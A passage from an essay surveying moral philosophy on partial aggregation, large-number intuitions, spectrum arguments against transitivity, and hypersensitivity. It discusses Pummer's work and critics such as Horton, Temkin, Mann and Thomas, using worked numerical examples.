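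A similar problem arises when the options arrive one after another. Suppose you are about to help the person in intense pain when you learn that you could help the 100 instead. You must switch. Your chance to help the first person passes, and you learn that you could help the 10,000. You must switch again. You end up relieving mild pain while somebody is left in intense pain, which you would have had to avoid if those had been your only two options. Muñoz counts inconsistency over time as another problem that *The Rules of Rescue* doesn't address, though he notes that the book mentions intransitivity. A defender could reply that each switch was right given what you could do at the time, but then who gets help depends on the order in which you learn of your options.

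### Groups with mixed claims

Partial aggregation can also go wrong with only two options, if people in the same group have different amounts at stake. Patrick Tomlin raised this kind of problem in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), and Joe Horton later argued that it leads to a fatal dilemma.

The table's figures illustrate one side of the dilemma. Suppose the first group has thirty people in mild pain, with claims totalling 750, and the second has ten people in moderate pain, with claims totalling 500. Each kind of pain is relevant to the other, so you must help the first group. Now add two people in intense pain, with claims of 100 each, to the first group, and one person in slightly less intense pain, with a claim of 90, to the second. You already had to help the first group, and it has gained more people, in worse pain, than the second has, so you should still help it.

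On ARC, the first group now falls behind, so you must help the second group. The new person in the second group has a claim of 90, and 25 is less than half of that, so the thirty mild pains no longer count and the first group's total drops to 200. The ten moderate pains still count, because 50 is half of 100, and the second group's total rises to 590.

The other side of Horton's dilemma concerns combining groups. Suppose one group loses to another, and the same happens in a second pair. On some versions of partial aggregation, the two losing groups combined can win against the two winning groups combined. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2025) argues that partial aggregation can avoid the reversal in the example about pain, which would be devastating, and that the reversal from combining groups is unavoidable but not devastating. If that is right, partial aggregation survives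 Horton's argument, but ARC as Voorhoeve first stated it does not, because it produces the devastating kind of reversal.

Mann's position is similar. She defends partial aggregation against Tomlin but develops new versions of it to avoid ARC's shortcomings. Other philosophers take the difficulties as a reason to return to full aggregation. *Partial Aggregation* (Bourguignon, Harney and Mossé 2025), an outline for a workshop at Manchester, still lists as an open question whether partial aggregation is consistent or collapses into full aggregation or scepticism about adding.

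### Limiting reasons and excusing choices

Pummer uses two ideas to keep small benefits from having too much influence. Partial aggregation limits how requiring reasons combine. Individualist permitting reasons don't change the balance of requiring reasons, but they allow you to act against it.

Only partial aggregation could explain why you must free Jones. If the laughs of billions of people added up to more requiring reason than his agony, a permitting reason to help him could at most make it permissible to free him, not wrong to leave him there. But partial aggregation does not explain why you may save 100 people when you could have saved 101, because all the claims in that case are equally strong.

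In a note, Pummer discusses a case where the two devices have similar effects. You can save A's life, or you can save B's life and also cure any number of headaches. Suppose, as before, that saving a life gives 100 units of requiring reason and that your permitting reason to save A covers a shortfall of up to 50. Suppose also that curing a headache gives a thousandth of a unit. If headaches add up without limit, you may save A if there are at most 50,000 of them, but with one more you must let her die. A stronger permitting reason only raises the limit. To say that you may save A however many headaches there are, you need to restrict how the headaches add up.

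Once you restrict it, though, it is harder to see how C's finger can add to the requiring reason on B's side, as Pummer says it does. If a finger is sufficiently similar to a life, then enough fingers outweigh a life, which few supporters of partial aggregation would accept. If it isn't, the finger presumably adds nothing, the reasons to save A and B are balanced, and you don't need a permitting reason to save A.

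Pummer could say that a finger alone cannot compete with a life but can still add to B's side, which already includes a life. But headaches could then add to B's side too, and enough of them would again exceed anything the permitting reason could offset. He could cap what small benefits add, so that no number of headaches was worth more than, say, 40 units. The finger would then count, and you could still save A however many headaches there were. This limit would differ from the one in his account of partial aggregation, which depends on how similar the harms are, and he would need to explain why it exists.

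Permitting reasons raise a further difficulty, because they have to combine across people if you are to be allowed to save 100 rather than 101. Suppose one person will die unless you leave a million people with headaches. Partial aggregation stops the requiring reasons to cure the headaches from adding up against her life, but you also have a million permitting reasons to cure them. If each covers half a thousandth of a unit, together they cover 500 units, five times the shortfall from letting her die. You would then be permitted, though not required, to cure the headaches, and partial aggregation was supposed to rule that out.

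Pummer could avoid this by limiting permitting reasons in the same way, so that reasons to prevent headaches cannot combine to make it permissible to let someone die. He would then need to explain which harms are relevant to permitting reasons as well as which are relevant to requiring reasons. The answers might differ, because a harm could be too small to help make a rescue required but large enough to help make it permissible.

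In *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2025), Kirsten Mann and Christian Barry of the Australian National University conclude that reconciling individualist permitting reasons with partial aggregation, and both with the rest of Pummer's account, takes more work than he suggests. Mann herself defends partial aggregation, so their criticism doesn't depend on rejecting limits on adding up harms. They also think Pummer has to do more to show that individualist permitting reasons are plausible.

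## Very large numbers and arguments by small steps

Partial aggregation gets much of its appeal from judgements about enormous numbers, such as that no number of headaches could matter more than a death. Nobody can picture a trillion headaches, so some philosophers think we should distrust our intuitions about them. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, defends these judgements against that doubt.

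Pummer's test case, which he calls Hangnails for Torture, is the claim that for any session of excruciating torture that one person endures for at least two years, some number of very mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, would be worse. This seems plainly false to many people.

### Numbers nobody can picture

Pummer calls the doubters Large Number Sceptics. They can still accept that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than a hundred thousand, because more pains of the same kind are worse, and you can know that without imagining either number. Hangnails for Torture is harder to judge because you have to weigh intensity against number. It takes about 525,000 one-minute pains to fill a year, and it might take billions of years' worth to outweigh the torture. Someone who tries to picture that may really be picturing a few hundred years, which would explain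 why the torture seems worse. John Broome, writing about tens of billions of people, says "these numbers are beyond intuition".

Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, takes a similar attitude toward what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that a large population of very happy people would be worse than a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living. Huemer counts the intuition against this claim among the best candidates for revision.

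Pummer grants that we cannot imagine such numbers, and asks what would seem true to us if we could. He argues that if we have good evidence that the torture would still seem worse, we have a reason to believe it is worse.

Pummer uses smaller numbers as evidence about very large ones. Two years of torture seems worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, or 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. People can imagine these amounts, for instance by picturing 128 people who each have hangnails for a year. If the hangnails would start to seem worse at some larger number, people should grow less confident as the number of years rises. But many people are just as confident at 128 years as at 4, so Pummer infers that they would still think the torture worse if they could imagine any number of hangnails.

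The weakness of this evidence is that it has to be extrapolated very far. If the hangnails would start to seem worse at a billion years, then 128 years is less than a millionth of the way there, and any loss of confidence might be too small to notice. Pummer thinks some people can grasp larger numbers, since a football fan may have a decent grasp of how many people fill a stadium. That extends the range to tens of thousands of years, which is still a very small part of a billion.

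A sceptic could also extrapolate in the other direction. Ten thousand hangnail pains, about a week's worth, might seem worse than one second of torture. Then 20,000 should seem worse than two seconds, and so on. At that rate, about 630 billion hangnail pains would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that once many people consider minutes, hours or days of torture, they doubt that any number of hangnail pains would be worse, and that this happens well before the numbers become unimaginable.

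This reply has an awkward consequence. Suppose enough hangnails would be worse than one second of torture, but no number would be worse than a day of it. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at some point adding a single second must make the torture so bad that no number of hangnails would be worse.

In 2013, Pummer concludes only that people who share his intuitions, and whose confidence holds steady, have a reason to reject Hangnails for Torture. He leaves open whether stronger reasons favour accepting it. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also argues that the sceptics' case should not convince us. He includes its more empirical versions, which appeal to findings such as our diminishing sensitivity to each further life lost, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and our tendency to feel more for a single victim than for a group. But even if our intuitions about large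 numbers are trustworthy, they may conflict with our other beliefs.

### From agony to a hangnail

Spectrum arguments reveal such a conflict. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer describes one that starts with one person in terrible pain, then moves to ten people in slightly less pain, then a hundred in slightly less pain still, and so on, until a vast group is in trivial pain. At each step, it seems better to help the larger group. Suppose these judgments are right and "better than" is transitive, which means that an option better than a second one is also better than anything the second one beats. Then helping the vast group is better than helping the one person in agony.

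Pummer names three responses: rejecting one of the steps, accepting the conclusion, or rejecting transitivity. Partial aggregation seems to give a reason to reject a step, because it doesn't allow small harms to add up against much graver ones. That works when the steps are large. But Pummer points out in a note to his 2022 essay that if each pain is only slightly less bad than the one before, it is very difficult to deny that neighbouring pains are similar enough to count against each other.

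The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that arguments like this give us strong reason to reject transitivity, though he also sees strong reason to keep it and doesn't say which should win. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, examines a version in which one person's pain gets longer instead of spreading to more people. It has three premises:

1. Finite Spectrum: a finite number of slight steps leads from the intensity of torture down to that of a hangnail.
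2. Tradeoffs: for any pain, however long, a slightly less intense pain would be worse if it lasted long enough.
3. Transitivity.

Together they imply that enough years of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer calls this conclusion Hangnails for Torture too, although here one person suffers all the hangnail pain.

The argument works only if "slight" has a fixed size. Suppose torture has an intensity of 100, and the intensity falls by 30, then 15, then 7.5, with each step half the size of the last. It would never fall below 40, however many steps there were. Pummer therefore fixes the meaning of "slight" so that no step is larger than the difference between feeling nothing and having a hangnail.

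Temkin finds both of the first two premises plausible, along with the claim that no amount of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. These three claims can't all be true if "better than" is transitive, so he takes their combined plausibility as evidence against transitivity.

### What it would take to reject a step

You could keep transitivity and deny Tradeoffs, for example by saying that extra duration adds less and less to how bad a pain is, so that the total badness approaches a limit. Pummer tests this with an example from Caspar Hare. A coin toss will decide whether you die at once or suffer for a very long time and then die. Someone offers you a candy bar to eat before the quick death, but if you accept, the period of suffering, if you get it, will be a million times longer. It is very hard to believe that you should ever accept. But if badness has a limit, you should accept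 when the original period is long enough, because multiplying it by a million would add less badness than the candy bar is worth.

The other way is to say that a slight drop in intensity can outweigh any increase in duration, however large. Pummer calls this a kind of fanaticism about slight differences in intensity. You could soften the claim by saying the longer pain is on a par with the shorter one, but he thinks that is only slightly less implausible.

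Pummer calls the problem with these views hypersensitivity, which occurs when a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another kind. In a later example, one life is radically better than an otherwise identical life merely because it contains one fewer stubbed toe.

### Doing without transitivity

Pummer argues against Temkin that giving up transitivity does not get rid of the problem. If you find hypersensitivity implausible, you have a reason to accept both Tradeoffs and a related principle he calls Tradeoffs*.

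Let A be two years of torture, let J be a pain that is worse than A, and let K be a pain slightly less intense than J. Under Tradeoffs, K will be worse than J if it lasts long enough, and under Tradeoffs*, K will also be worse than A if it lasts long enough. It would be strange if lasting longer could make K worse than J but no duration could make it worse than A. Pummer's "Tradeoffs Consistency" is the claim that if you accept Tradeoffs, you should also accept Tradeoffs*.

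With Tradeoffs*, the argument about hangnail pain no longer needs transitivity, because every step makes a comparison with the same two years of torture. Three years of torture is worse than two. By Tradeoffs*, some longer period of slightly less intense pain is also worse than two years of torture. By the same principle, so is some still longer period at the next intensity down. After enough steps, some number of years of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture.

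So Temkin's three claims conflict with something plausible even if transitivity is false. We therefore have less reason than he supposes to believe all three together, and less reason to reject transitivity because it conflicts with them. Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most weak reason to reject transitivity, which isn't enough to outweigh the strong reasons for accepting it.

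One objection is that Tradeoffs Consistency is plausible only because transitivity is. If K is worse than J and J is worse than A, transitivity already guarantees that K is worse than A, so Pummer may still be relying on transitivity. He replies that transitivity implies Tradeoffs Consistency but not the other way round. Tradeoffs Consistency covers only special cases, in which K is slightly less intense than J and much longer. Many people would still believe it in those cases even if they doubted transitivity in general. He adds that Tradeoffs Consistency is appealing in the way that treating like cases alike is, whereas transitivity is appealing for a different reason.

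Another objection draws on Temkin's view that how good something is may depend on what you compare it with. If so, extra duration might matter in one comparison and not in another. Pummer answers that Temkin holds this view and still finds transitivity plausible, since otherwise he would face no paradox, and that Tradeoffs Consistency should likewise remain plausible. This is a good reply to Temkin, but it would be less persuasive to someone who took the comparative view further and found neither principle attractive.

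Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, also defends transitivity against spectrum arguments, using variations that mix good and bad experiences. In these variations, opponents of transitivity have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which is impossible. Pummer notes that his own argument uses only claims about what is worse than what, not claims about what is good or bad.

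### Heaps of sand

Many philosophers suspect that spectrum arguments are a version of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Ten billion grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. It seems to follow, after enough removals, that a single grain is a heap. Something must be wrong with that argument, and perhaps the same thing is wrong with spectrum arguments.

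In his 2022 chapter *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer rejects this diagnosis, using the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion as his main example. At each step of that argument, the quality of life falls slightly and the number of people rises enormously. Parfit thought it enough to point out that the steps of a heap argument are supposed to make no difference, whereas each step here is supposed to be an improvement. Pummer doesn't think that settles it, because you can also build a heap argument in which each pile is slightly flatter than the last but has many more grains, and is claimed to be "heapier". He thinks the important difference between the arguments is their subject matter.

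If a pile of sand is a borderline heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two ways of describing the same pile. Once you know how the sand is arranged, there is nothing more to find out, and you could draw the line wherever you liked. But when you ask whether some number of people with slightly worse lives would be better than the original population, "better" and "not better" describe different ways for things to be. It may be unsettled which answer is correct, and you can't settle it by deciding how to use a word.

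Hypersensitivity marks another difference. Suppose you reject a step, and say that no number of people at a certain quality of life would be better than a million people whose lives are slightly better. Compare each of these populations with that million:

| Population | Compared with a million people at the higher quality |
|---|---|
| A trillion people at the higher quality | radically better |
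| A trillion people at the slightly lower quality | not better |

A slight difference in quality has made a radical difference in value. This conclusion assumes that many more good lives would be much better, which is controversial, but it is harder to deny that many more terrible lives would be much worse. The heap argument is different, because a trillion grains of sand spread in a nearly flat layer may be no heapier than a million spread the same way. You can therefore reject a step of that argument without saying that a slight change in shape makes a radical difference.

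Pummer argues that the hypersensitivity remains even if there is no definite quality of life at which the step fails, because this only makes it indefinite where the hypersensitivity occurs. He compares this to a hundred possible worlds that are exactly alike in every natural respect, of which ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. That would be absurd, and no less absurd if it were indeterminate which world was the exception.

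A better objection is that the two populations in the table differ in a trillion slight ways, which together may not be slight. Pummer accepts this and changes the argument so that only one person's quality of life drops at a time. If transitivity holds and the original step fails, one of these smaller steps must fail. One person's slightly lower quality of life would then outweigh adding any number of people with good lives.

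Pummer can also define hypersensitivity without the words "slight" and "radical". Roughly, it occurs when one difference matters at least as much as any number of other differences, each at least as large as the first.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, which predates Pummer's chapter, notes that Pummer quickly sets aside the comparison with heaps in his 2017 paper. Thomas shows that vagueness does explain some spectrum arguments. Say that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more total pleasure. If each pleasure in a series lasts twice as long as the one before and is only slightly less intense, each seems to outdo its predecessor. Yet a barely noticeable pleasure at the end of the series can't outdo an ecstatic one at the start, because it is never ecstatic.

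The puzzle arises because "ecstatic" is vague. Suppose there are a thousand acceptable places to draw the line between ecstatic and non-ecstatic pleasures, each between a different pair of neighbouring pleasures. Each step then fails if the line is drawn in one of those places and holds if it is drawn in any of the other 999. This helps explain why every step looks right even though they cannot all be true. Thomas suggests that "better than" may be vague in the same way, and argues that no general difference between spectrum arguments and heap arguments rules this out.

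Thomas doesn't claim that vagueness is the right diagnosis of every spectrum argument, but says that to resist this diagnosis you would need to find a relevant difference between "better than" and "outdoes". Hypersensitivity is a good candidate for that difference. A slight difference in intensity decides whether one pleasure outdoes another, wherever you draw the line for "ecstatic", but only because we defined "outdoes" that way. With "better than", a slight difference in intensity decides how much something matters, and this is true wherever you draw the line. Vagueness can explain why we don't notice which step fails, but it doesn't make the failure easier to believe. You might still accept some hypersensitivity if you found Hangnails for Torture even less believable.

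### A cutoff for relevant harms

Pummer now leans against limits on aggregation. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), he describes a planned book, *Hypersensitive Ethics*, in which he argues that hypersensitivity doesn't exist. He takes this to support the view that, for any amount of intense pain, some amount of mild pain is worse. In 2013 he had argued that we have a reason to reject a claim of this kind, but he left open whether that reason could be outweighed, so the two positions are consistent.

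The papers on hypersensitivity concern which outcomes are better, whereas partial aggregation concerns what you have reason to do, so applying the argument to partial aggregation is an inference. A simple case shows why someone might draw it. Suppose again that a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim against it. You can relieve either the pain of one person, whose claim has a strength of 100, or the pain of a million people, whose claims each have a strength of 50. All of the million claims count, so the totals are 100 against 50 million, and you must help the million.

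Now suppose the one person's pain is very slightly worse, with a strength of 100.1. Half of that is 50.05, so none of the million claims counts any more, and you must help the one person. The same would happen if there were a billion people in the larger group. An extra tenth of a unit of pain in one person has cancelled the claims of any number of others, even though each of them is in far more than a tenth of a unit of pain.

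A defender of partial aggregation could reply that slight differences often determine what you must do. If two groups' claims are almost equal, a little extra pain on one side can decide which group you must help. But in that case the reasons were already nearly balanced, whereas here 50 million units of reason disappear at once. The defender could also deny that reasons have to behave as values do. Perhaps relevance depends on what each person could decently ask of another, as Voorhoeve thinks, and decency has sharp limits. Such limits would need an argument, because it is hard to see why someone could decently ask for your help when a stranger's pain is at 100 but not when it is at 100.1.

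Claims could instead lose weight gradually. Suppose a claim counts in full if it is at least 60% as strong as its strongest rival, counts for nothing at 40% or below, and counts for a steadily rising share of its strength in between. If a million people have claims of 40 and one person has a claim of 99.9, each of the million claims keeps about 0.2% of its strength. Their total is still about 80,000, so you must help the million. If the one person's claim rises to 100, none of the million claims counts. This drop is smaller than before, but a large enough group could make it any size. To avoid it, every claim would have to keep some weight, however weak it was. Enough headaches would then outweigh a death, unless their total weight had a limit. With a limit, a billion more people in pain could make almost no difference, which is hard to accept for the same reason as the deal with the candy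 bar.
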